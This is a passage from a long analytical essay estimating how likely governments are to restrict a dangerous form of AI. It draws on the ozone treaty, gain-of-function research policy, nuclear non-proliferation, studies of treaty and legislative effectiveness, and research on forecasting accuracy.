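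Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink*, modelled what this radiation would have done to plants. They also assumed that CFCs grew by 3% a year, and they used the simulated ultraviolet levels in a model of how vegetation grows and stores carbon. Since nobody knows exactly how badly so much radiation would harm plants, they tried weaker and stronger effects. By the end of the century in these simulations, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon, and the extra carbon dioxide in the air caused 0.5 to 1°C of warming. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases and would have added about 1.7°C directly, for a total of roughly 2.5°C.

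These models show what would have happened if nobody had ever reacted, which isn't quite the counterfactual that r requires. Consumers had already started avoiding spray cans in the 1970s, and some companies might have switched without a treaty. But no consumer could protect the ozone layer alone, and a company that switched alone would have paid more than its competitors. Without political action, CFC use would probably have continued for many years, though perhaps not at 3% growth until 2065, because growth at that rate would have put governments under enormous pressure to act long before then. The Montreal Protocol may therefore have prevented a few decades of severe damage rather than the full catastrophe in the simulation, since a later treaty might have prevented the rest.

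Several things made the problem easier to solve than AI would be. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs were also a small part of these companies' business. DuPont fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. One commenter, replying to Soares's argument about COVID (discussed below), recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them."

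DuPont largely stopped looking for CFC substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when regulation looked likely. Political action helped create the substitutes that later made such action look easy. It might also lead companies to develop alternatives to a dangerous form of AI if they could earn almost as much from a safer one, but not if the dangerous capability is what customers want.

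The visible damage also helped, because the Antarctic ozone hole alarmed the public. Governments signed the treaty and accepted its expensive restriction on CFCs before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

People also had time to correct mistakes in protecting the ozone layer. In 2018, scientists discovered that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government took action, and the violation delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

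The world was also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have used bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently. If companies had chosen it, a severe ozone hole might have existed everywhere by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

### Why COVID made some people more pessimistic

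Since 2011, scientists and governments have argued about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. That year, the public learned that teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The original virus had killed about half the people known to have caught it.

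Estimates of the danger of such experiments vary widely. In 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of this work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Given how many people a pandemic could kill, that meant an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would cause less than one accidental pandemic in 33 billion years. When an estimate is that small, the chance that the argument behind it is wrong matters more than the estimate itself.

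COVID then killed tens of millions of people, a reminder of how deadly a new virus can be. Whether the pandemic began with infected animals or a laboratory accident remains unsettled.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, expected governments to learn very little from the pandemic. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), he says that in early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to try to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice. He argued that if they couldn't get gain-of-function research banned after a pandemic, they wouldn't get AI research banned, which is much harder.

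He had good reasons for calling the biological case easier. Governments pay for much of the research and could simply stop. Hardly anyone makes money from it, and he describes the interests behind it as about half a dozen researchers who think it's cool and might be helpful. AI companies expect to make fortunes, and the argument that their products will kill everyone is more abstract than a pandemic that has just happened. Yet by October 2022, he thought campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing." The American government was still funding the research, and a global ban was not close. Congress had also dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a large spending bill.

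Soares considers two reasons for hope. The first is that AI may need only small, simple interventions from governments, but he can't see what they would be. The second is that people who understand the risks may hold more senior positions by 2041. He has some sympathy for this idea, but he wants its supporters to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence then than they had in 2021.

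His argument matters for r because much of the hope for political action depends on a crisis. In the seven-step example with a 10% chance of a crisis, almost all of the 4.9% came from assuming that a crisis would raise each step's chance of success to 90%. If governments respond to a crisis no better than they do at other times, r falls to 0.16%.

### Governments can fail at easy things and succeed at hard ones

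Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to So8res that governments are large and inconsistent, and can be competent at one task but incompetent at an easier one. He tentatively suggested that there might be a 10% chance of a sensible response to AI, and pointed out that COVID is only one example.

He also asked for examples of governments doing well on something harder. One commenter, Mau, offered nuclear non-proliferation, because countries wanted nuclear weapons far more than anyone wanted gain-of-function research. Another, LawrenceC, answered that the two superpowers both wanted to stop the spread and could put pressure on the countries they protected, but agreed that non-proliferation was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. Mau replied that this was enough to prove Kokotajlo's point.

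Mau was right, because the inference from COVID assumes that governments that fail at an easier task will also fail at every harder one, and nuclear weapons are a counterexample. LawrenceC's objection still matters for AI because it explains why non-proliferation worked as well as it did. The superpowers already had the bomb and were trying to keep it from others, but they would have to forgo superintelligence themselves. Mau suspected that a serious AI accident would give the United States and China a strong reason to discourage risky work, but they would also have to believe that such work was too risky for them, not only for others.

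In the discussion that followed his debate with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo wrote that opponents of gain-of-function research had managed to ban it once, but "the ban just didn't stick." In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the American government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and reviewed such projects individually instead. The government had adopted the restriction without a pandemic to prompt it, and kept it for three years. Ngo argued more broadly that many people strongly oppose new technology and often get their way, although not always on the technologies that most deserve opposition.

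Governments also responded to COVID in very different ways. Taiwan recorded only seven deaths in 2020. By the middle of 2022, COVID had killed about 3,000 people per million in the United States and fewer than 400 per million in Australia. The success of some governments suggests that the others didn't have to fail, and that a few different decisions or advisers might have changed the outcome. But Taiwan had learned from the SARS outbreak of 2003, and Australia is an island. Both could also protect their own people by closing their borders, which wouldn't protect a country from another country's superintelligence.

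It is also doubtful that anyone had tried very hard. LawrenceC said that even the people in his circles who worked on biological risks weren't really focusing on gain-of-function research. Others asked which campaigns had failed, and nobody produced a list. A failure after little effort is weaker evidence of what serious campaigns could achieve than Soares assumes. One of his defenders replied that governments would have to handle AI better than they had ever handled anything, and that COVID was probably the closest thing to a test that anyone would get.

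Several AI safety researchers, including Rohin Shah, hoped that a frightening accident would persuade AI companies to change course. They had never expected warning events to work through governments. A change of course by the companies could save everyone, but it would lower c instead of raising r.

The forecaster Eli Lifland tried to put a number on the question. He multiplied four guesses to find the chance that one or more warning events would make the difference between doom and a good future, assuming that doom would follow without them:

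| Step | Lifland's guess |
|---|---|
| At least one warning event happens | 75% |
| People working on AI safety have a good plan for it | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% |
| The plan makes the difference | 5% |

The product is 0.66%, between the two disputed estimates. It isn't quite an estimate of r, because the plan might involve companies as well as governments, and other people's plans or other routes to political action could also work. He wrote the numbers quickly and called them very rough.

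Lifland's result is low because he gave the fourth step, the plan itself working, only a 5% chance. He gave the first three steps together a 13% chance, so he didn't think influencing events was hopeless. If the plan had a 30% chance of working, the result would be 3.9%. COVID provides some evidence about the third step, but very little about the fourth.

### What the United States has done since 2025

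The situation that Soares described in 2022 has changed. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which blamed the Biden administration for allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. The Biden administration's new rules were due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order directed officials to revise or replace those rules within 120 days.

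The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began carrying out the order in June. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) ended support for such work in countries like China and in others without adequate oversight. It suspended the remaining projects and allowed no exceptions.

More than 40 grants lost their funding. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. An NIH official listed 172 more that the government might suspend. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it's an unlikely cause of the next great pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so governments can restrict a lot of research without restricting the most dangerous kind.

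The replacement policy arrived more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal funding for research that aims to produce any of seven results, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be serious. The results include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread, changing which species it can infect, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. The policy also covers mirror bacteria, so the United States has restricted them before anyone has made one.

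A project that would only "potentially" produce one of these results can still get funding if a new review body finds that it doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research. Scientists must first classify their own proposals, and the review body can check up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose all federal funding for biology for up to five years.

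NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Supporters agree it is a big change. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a group that campaigns against risky virology, says the policy covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

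The policy may have much less effect than that suggests. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy will take effect in mid-November 2026 and applies only to research with federal support. According to a footnote in the policy, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research in the United States. A private laboratory that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules, though refusing could make it harder to get federal money later. Laboratories abroad can continue with other funding. A future president could also withdraw the policy, as Trump replaced the previous administration's rules.

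The policy is also unclear about which experiments it allows. It says that possible medical benefits "should be weighed" against the dangers, so a sympathetic official could approve a risky experiment, or a cautious official could block a harmless one. Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules, but he thinks this policy could turn out to be both too loose and too strict, according to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

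Many specialists oppose the policy altogether. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes a hospital's director of infection prevention, who says ending the funding removes an important defense against future outbreaks. If he is right, the policy could increase the danger in some ways while reducing it in others.

The most important consequence for Soares's argument is that "approximately nothing" no longer accurately describes what governments have done. The United States, which funds more medical research than any other country, has adopted a ban on paying for these experiments. Anyone who used the lack of American action as evidence that r is tiny should now raise their estimate of adoption.

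How far they should raise it depends on whether COVID caused the ban. COVID probably helped, because the suspicion that it came from a laboratory made the research much less popular, especially among Republicans. But the 2014 pause came before COVID, so another restriction might have followed anyway. The arrival of a new president who distrusted the agencies that had funded the research seems to have mattered more than better advice from scientists, and campaigners could hardly have planned that in 2021. Warning events may sometimes lead to political action through elections and anger at officials. This route is less predictable than the one Soares was testing, and it can also produce badly designed rules.

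The part of his argument about global coordination still holds. He asked whether the world could ban the research, and it hasn't. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and the policy that followed hasn't yet stopped anyone who can find private or foreign money. If AI advances as fast as many pessimists expect, a restriction five years after the first disaster could easily be too late.

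### How much three cases can support

The three cases differ in almost everything that affects the chance of success:

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone layer | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Billions of deaths in a large war | Severe radiation and about 2.5°C of extra warming by 2100 | A pandemic with millions of deaths or more |
| Without political action | Probably more nuclear powers, but nobody knows how many | Many more years of growing damage, then perhaps a late response | More experiments, mostly with public money |
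| Who wanted the technology | Armies and governments | Companies that could sell substitutes | A small number of scientists |
| What governments adopted | A nearly universal treaty, inspections, pressure on allies | A universal treaty that they tightened repeatedly | An American pause from 2014 to 2017 and a funding ban in 2026 |
| Effect | Nine nuclear powers; some of the credit belongs to alliances, cost and luck | Almost complete elimination of CFCs | Unknown so far |
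| Could the world survive violations? | Yes, several so far | Yes | Perhaps not, if the pathogen is bad enough |

Even if Soares had been completely right and gain-of-function research was a clear failure, that single failure would rule out almost nothing. The formula behind the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 95% on the chance that political action succeeds.

That calculation treats the cases as repeated trials with the same chance of success. Soares was making a more interesting claim, that COVID had revealed what governments are like. Someone might begin by thinking it equally likely that governments are responsive, with a 50% chance of acting well after a warning event, or hopeless, with a chance of one in a thousand. Their overall estimate would be about 25%. A failure is twice as likely if governments are hopeless, so the probability that they are responsive would fall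 from one half to one third:

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.33

The overall estimate would then drop to about 17%. Bringing it below 1% would take six independent failures, and reaching 0.2% would take nine.

Soares could reply that AI is much harder to control than gain-of-function research, so 17% is far too high for AI. If success with AI were ten times less likely, the estimate would be 1.7%. To get to 0.1%, it would have to be about 170 times less likely. Someone could believe that, but they would need evidence, because the low estimate would then come almost entirely from their opinion about how much harder AI is to control, and very little from the failure after COVID.

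A single success is equally limited evidence. If governments had only a 5% chance of solving each problem like the ozone layer, they would still have a 64% chance of solving at least one out of 20. People would naturally remember that success and cite it. The Montreal Protocol therefore can't show that r is high even for environmental problems, let alone for a technology that companies and armies both badly want.

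This record is harder to reconcile with an extremely low success rate. If each attempt had a one in a thousand chance, governments would need about 690 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding once, and there have been far fewer serious attempts than that to stop a global technological danger. A pessimist can still point to the profits from AI, the difficulty of inspection or the danger of a single violation. The nuclear case weakens the first two arguments, since armies badly wanted the bomb and some countries hid their programs for years. It supports the third, because six more countries got the bomb anyway.

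Governments acted slowly in all three cases. They took 25 years after Hiroshima to bring the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force and 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning to sign the Montreal Protocol. The American funding ban came about 15 years after the bird flu experiments. Governments moved faster once something had alarmed them, opening the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature four years after China's first nuclear test and signing the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. Anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years has to hope that a warning comes early enough and that governments respond to it as quickly as they did to these events.

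## Statistical studies of treaties and legislation

Three histories are too few to give a success rate, but researchers have also compared large numbers of treaties and thousands of proposed laws. The treaty studies mostly help estimate efficacy, and the legislation studies help estimate adoption. None covers anything as demanding as a worldwide halt to a profitable technology.

### How often treaties work

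Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) state their main result in the title of their review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries, and combined 199 estimates from the 82 better studies. Because the outcomes ranged from trade to child labor, they converted every estimate into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a value far from zero.

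Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Some may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman link the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labor. They suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

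Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only one of the four design features in the review that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. This gives some reason to doubt that inspections without penalties could hold back AI, but oversight in many human rights treaties means a committee that reads governments' own reports, which is very different from an inspector inside a data center. The review may also overstate the effect of enforcement, because governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply.

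Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, as Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* This is probably because exporters profit when both sides keep the agreement. Under a halt to AI, every company would have a reason to break the agreement unless its leaders believed they would die too. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better, which is more encouraging for a deal among the few countries that control the supply of advanced chips.

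The averages don't show how large the effects are, because a Z-statistic measures only how clearly researchers can detect an effect. A treaty that cut violations by half, with a standard error of 40 percentage points, would have a Z of 1.25, while one that cut them by 2%, with a standard error of half a point, would have a Z of 4. Trade economists have so much data that they can find effects that would be too small to detect in a study of a few weapons programs. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some of the treaties without measurable effects may simply lack good studies.

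An average can also hide a treaty's strong effect on the things it covers. *Big Treaties, Small Effects* examines 27 trade agreements that the United States made under a 1934 law. They didn't increase total American imports from the other countries, but they greatly increased imports of specific products. Even for trade treaties, which have a good record, the evidence is less certain than it looks. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,547 estimates from 71 papers of how much the World Trade Organization and its predecessor affected trade. The estimates differ widely in size, and some are negative.

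Hoffman and colleagues' review lowers expectations for a typical treaty, but it doesn't report what share of treaties worked, so it can't be used directly as an efficacy rate. It could also be too pessimistic or too optimistic about an AI treaty. Governments lose little when a typical treaty fails, and they might try much harder to keep one that they thought their survival depended on. But a treaty that only halved violations would count as a success in such a review, and that standard is too low for superintelligence.

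### Countries that sign because they have nothing to give up

Countries choose which treaties to join, and this can make a useless treaty look very effective. In a hypothetical world of 100 countries, 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons and all join a treaty against them. The other 20 want a bomb, but ten of them join anyway. Five of those ten later start weapons programs, and so do five of the ten that stayed out. The rate is therefore 6% among the 90 members and 50% among the ten outsiders. The treaty appears to have cut the rate by almost 90%, although it had no effect.

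The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in a 2016 study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains their method. Fuhrmann and Lupu summarized 13 quantitative studies. Six had found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

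Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in a given year. They then matched members with nonmembers that had been about equally likely to join and were similar in other ways. If the matching works, the two groups wanted nuclear weapons about equally, and any difference in how often they pursued them is the effect of the treaty. They estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year, 83% lower than the 6.65% chance for a nonmember.

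The matching can only use what researchers know about each country, and they may not know that a government secretly wants a bomb. Researchers also disagree about when some programs began and ended, and there are so few programs that reclassifying one or two can change the results. According to CSIS, hidden differences between the countries would have to be quite large to reverse Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding. Smaller differences could still have exaggerated it. The comparison could also underestimate the treaty's effect, because its members also put pressure on countries that haven't joined.

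If the yearly rates stayed constant, a country outside the treaty would have a 50% chance of starting a program within ten years, and a member would have an 11% chance. If eight such countries decided independently, the chance that none would start a program in that time would be 0.4% without the treaty and 40% with it. In this calculation the treaty greatly reduces the risk, but there is still a 60% chance that at least one country starts a program.

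### How often American policy changes

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is based on a random sample of issues, whereas most accounts of lobbying describe famous victories or scandals. The researchers picked organizations from federal lobbying records, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. The researchers followed each issue for about four years.

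Policy didn't change on 58 of the issues. It changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27. The president's position made a large difference:

| Issues | Number | Significant change within two years | Significant change within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98 | 17 (17%) | 27 (28%) |
| White House wanted change | 12 | 7 (58%) | 8 (67%) |
| White House defended existing policy | 18 | 1 (6%) | 3 (17%) |

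One of the three changes in the bottom row happened because a new president reversed his predecessor's position. Campaigners who can't persuade one president may therefore succeed with the next, if they have time to wait.

Money mattered less than many people assume, partly because most issues had well-funded groups on both sides. Baumgartner and colleagues found that campaigns for change with much more money than their opponents did somewhat better in the first two years, but found no significant advantage after four years. Businesses beat labor unions on nine of the 11 issues where they opposed each other. When businesses alone faced coalitions of citizens' groups with unions or professional associations, they won only nine of 16.

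These rates probably overestimate the chance of adopting a strict halt. Many of the issues were minor, and a "significant change" could loosen a rule as well as tighten one. Very few of the campaigns threatened the main business of some of the world's richest companies. On the other hand, four years is a short time in politics, lobbying on 87 of the issues continued after the first two years, and hardly any of the campaigns could claim that everyone's life was at stake. Policy changed significantly on four of the seven issues with the most public attention, compared with seven of the 29 with the least, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

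### Whose support matters

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied a much larger set of proposals in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they supported a specific policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded the positions of powerful interest groups.

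Gilens and Page found that a proposal had about an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance when four in five did. Interest groups mattered about as much, with a 16% chance when they strongly opposed a proposal and 47% when they strongly supported it. Once Gilens and Page accounted for both, the preferences of people with middle incomes made almost no difference, and newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

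That conclusion has been disputed since. Bashir (2015) criticized the statistical analysis that Gilens and Page used to choose between theories of who governs. Affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose support affected the outcome. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%.

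In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (May 2026), the political scientist Peter Enns objects that the affluent people in this research are roughly the top 20%, not the truly rich. He also raises Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that exists within each of two groups disappears when researchers combine them. For example, support from poorer people might help both the proposals that richer people like more and the ones they like less, yet seem to make no difference overall. Enns still finds that proposals become law more often when the affluent support them more than other people do, but he thinks a different mechanism explains this.

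For a restriction on AI, opposition from organized interests probably matters more than the gap between income groups. When 80% of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43% of the time. A 16% chance against strong opposition from interest groups is still far from negligible, but that estimate may be somewhat too high for a new idea, because pollsters mostly ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing.

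### How long laws last

A restriction also has to stay in force. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied whether policies last, using more than 800 US state policies put to referendum since 1900. He compared measures that passed with measures that failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Something as minor as bad weather on election day could have changed many of these results, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

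A century after the vote, a little under 80% of the measures that had narrowly passed were in effect, compared with a little under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed measures passed within a few years or decades, but winning the first time still made a large difference for generations. Freitas-Groff found similar patterns in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums, although failed bills in Congress often returned in a weaker form.

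He thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote, and he found that policies persisted less when they were likely to attract more interest later. People would be much less likely to stop paying attention to a ban on a technology worth trillions of dollars, since the companies would have a reason to fight it every year.

If bans disappeared at a constant rate and 80% survived a century, a ban would have a 94% chance of lasting 30 years. With the 5% yearly chance of collapse in the earlier example, the chance would be only 21%. The 94% is probably too high for AI even apart from the lobbying. Freitas-Groff checked whether a policy was in effect at later dates, so a law that a state had repealed and then restored could still count as having lasted, whereas a gap of a few years in a ban on superintelligence might be fatal.

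### Whether disasters lead to laws

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing events" for disasters that suddenly draw attention to a problem. One example in his book *After Disaster* (1997) is the March 1989 accident in which the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued over oil-spill legislation for more than a decade, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act less than 17 months after the accident. Birkland also found that disasters have more influence when organized experts already have a policy to promote. Scientists and engineers filled this role for earthquakes, but there was mostly no such group for hurricanes.

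Studies with larger samples are less encouraging. Nohrstedt and colleagues (2021) compared natural disasters with changes in disaster policy in 85 countries over eight years. Countries that had suffered more disasters, or worse ones, were generally no more likely to improve their policies. However, most governments already know that floods and earthquakes happen, so they may learn little from another one. They would learn much more from the first serious AI disaster.

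A disaster can also produce the opposite of what campaigners want. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) studied what American state legislatures did after mass shootings. A single shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced over the following year by 15%. It also increased the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions by 75% in states with Republican legislatures, but had no significant effect on the number of laws passed in states with Democratic ones.

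Guns were already one of the most partisan subjects in American politics, so both parties had an explanation ready when a shooting happened. The same could happen with AI if the parties take fixed positions before the first disaster. One side might demand a halt, and the other might demand that the country build better AI to defend itself. The seven-step example assumed that a crisis would raise the chance of success at every step to 90%, and these studies suggest this is too optimistic for most disasters.

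### Multiplying adoption by efficacy

If the White House opposed a restriction, the United States would have a 17% chance of adopting it within four years, judging by the 18 issues of this kind in Baumgartner and colleagues' study. Gilens and Page's estimate for proposals that face strong opposition from interest groups is almost the same.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's rates provide a figure for efficacy. In the example with eight countries, one or more would almost certainly have started a weapons program within ten years without the treaty. With it, the chance that none did was about 40%. Multiplying the two gives:

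3/18 × 0.40 ≈ 6.7%

The product of the adoption rate and efficacy is 6.7%, or 67 times one in a thousand. The adoption rate comes from only three successes, and its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 41%, but even the lower end gives a product of 1.4%. If selection explained the whole difference between treaty members and outsiders, efficacy would be zero. Giving that possibility a 50% chance would still leave a product of 3.3%.

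None of these figures is an estimate of r, because they combine the adoption of ordinary American policies with the efficacy of a worldwide treaty. A pessimist can reasonably ask for several discounts:

| Further assumption | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 6.7% |
| A rival government must also agree, with the same chance, independently | 1/6 | 1.1% |
| A strict halt is a third as likely as an ordinary significant change | 1/3 | 0.37% |
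| AI is twice as hard to control as nuclear weapons programs | 1/2 | 0.19% |
| There is only an even chance that the halt comes in time | 1/2 | 0.09% |

These assumptions lower the result to about 0.1%, and none is absurd. But the first applies an American rate from the studies to another country, and the other three are guesses. The first is also probably too pessimistic, because two rivals negotiating with each other don't decide independently. If the second government had a 50% chance of agreeing once the first was willing, the final figure would be 0.28%.

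The table also leaves out everything that might raise the estimate. Campaigners could have more than four years, the next president could support them, and leaders might make an unusual effort if they feared for their own lives. A pessimist wouldn't have to dispute each of these if they had one very strong reason to expect failure, such as that inspectors could never find a small AI project. With a 17% chance of adoption, that reason would have to lower efficacy from 40% to 0.6%.

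## Forecasts, and how well people judge unlikely political events

No count of past cases supports an r as low as one in a thousand, so anyone who believes that figure must be relying partly on judgment. Psychologists have spent decades checking how often judgments about politics turn out to be right. They measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Events that a well-calibrated person gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

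### Events that experts called impossible

The best-known test began in the 1980s, when Philip Tetlock started asking political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts to predict events. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping the same strength or gaining strength at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was.

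The project ran for almost 20 years. A reviewer of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, reports 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) gives about 28,000 predictions, but Gardner and Tetlock probably counted each question once rather than counting its three outcomes separately.

Events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, according to Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). About 27% of the events they called certain didn't happen. They were also overconfident about less extreme forecasts. Events they were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

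Experts calling a worldwide ban on AI impossible doesn't mean it has a 15% chance. One of the three outcomes in Tetlock's questions always happened, so an outcome picked at random had a 33% chance, and the outcomes experts ruled out happened much less often than that. His questions were also hard. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Collins cites, thinks the experts would have looked better if Tetlock had included some easy ones. A pessimist would say that a ban on AI is an easy question, because the world clearly won't ban its most profitable technology.

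The scale was also coarse. An expert who used whole points and thought an event had a 3% chance had to choose between 0% and 10%, so many of the "nearly impossible" events may have been ones that experts thought had a chance of a few percent. But such events should happen far less than 15% of the time. If experts were wrong about hopeless bans only a tenth as often as they were on Tetlock's questions, 1.5% of the bans they called nearly impossible would still happen.

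Some experts were much more likely than others to call things impossible. Tetlock called these experts hedgehogs because they explained everything with one big idea. According to Gardner and Tetlock, hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes, who combined many smaller ideas and often said "however", did somewhat better than random. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. An r of 0.1% is the kind of forecast that did worst if it comes from one big idea, such as that governments never give up a profitable technology.

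Both groups usually calculated the odds as if their own view of the world were correct. Collins reports that few of them considered how likely the event would be if they were wrong. The formula in *Probing the Improbable* corrects this mistake.

Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec was considering independence. Their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the question into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes. Someone who imagines many detailed routes to an AI treaty will probably overestimate r in the same way.

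Simple rules that predicted things would go on as before also beat the experts. Such a rule would predict no worldwide ban on AI. That supports the pessimists' view that a ban is unlikely, but doesn't show whether the chance is 5% or 0.1%.

### What later tournaments tested

In 2011, an American intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament between five teams. Forecasts were scored by the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Tetlock's team won by finding talented forecasters, training them and combining their answers. The best of these forecasters became known as superforecasters. The team's scores were 25% to 70% better than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market where intelligence analysts could use classified information.

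These results provide almost no evidence about how well people judge probabilities below 5%, because the organizers chose questions about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They admit that nobody has tested whether their way of choosing and training forecasters works for extreme risks, or knows at what point it stops helping.

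Tetlock, Lu and Mellers were replying to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, who had called the program a "masquerade" for assessing extreme risks with tournaments instead of more rigorous statistical methods. They answer that the program was never meant to assess extreme risks. They add that people can't prepare for every disaster someone imagines, so they have to judge which ones are likely enough to matter. They ask what a president would have done in the fall of 2019 if his estimate of the chance of a pandemic the following year had risen from 1% to 10%. Small probabilities can therefore be important even though nobody knows how well people estimate them.

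Slow political change might be a better comparison with an AI treaty. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to carry out at least one verifiable nuclear test and then declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts could not be scored until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

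So expertise can help people predict the spread of a dangerous technology decades ahead. But the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. Tetlock and Karvetski's team also used only topics where between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years, so it again left out extremely rare events.

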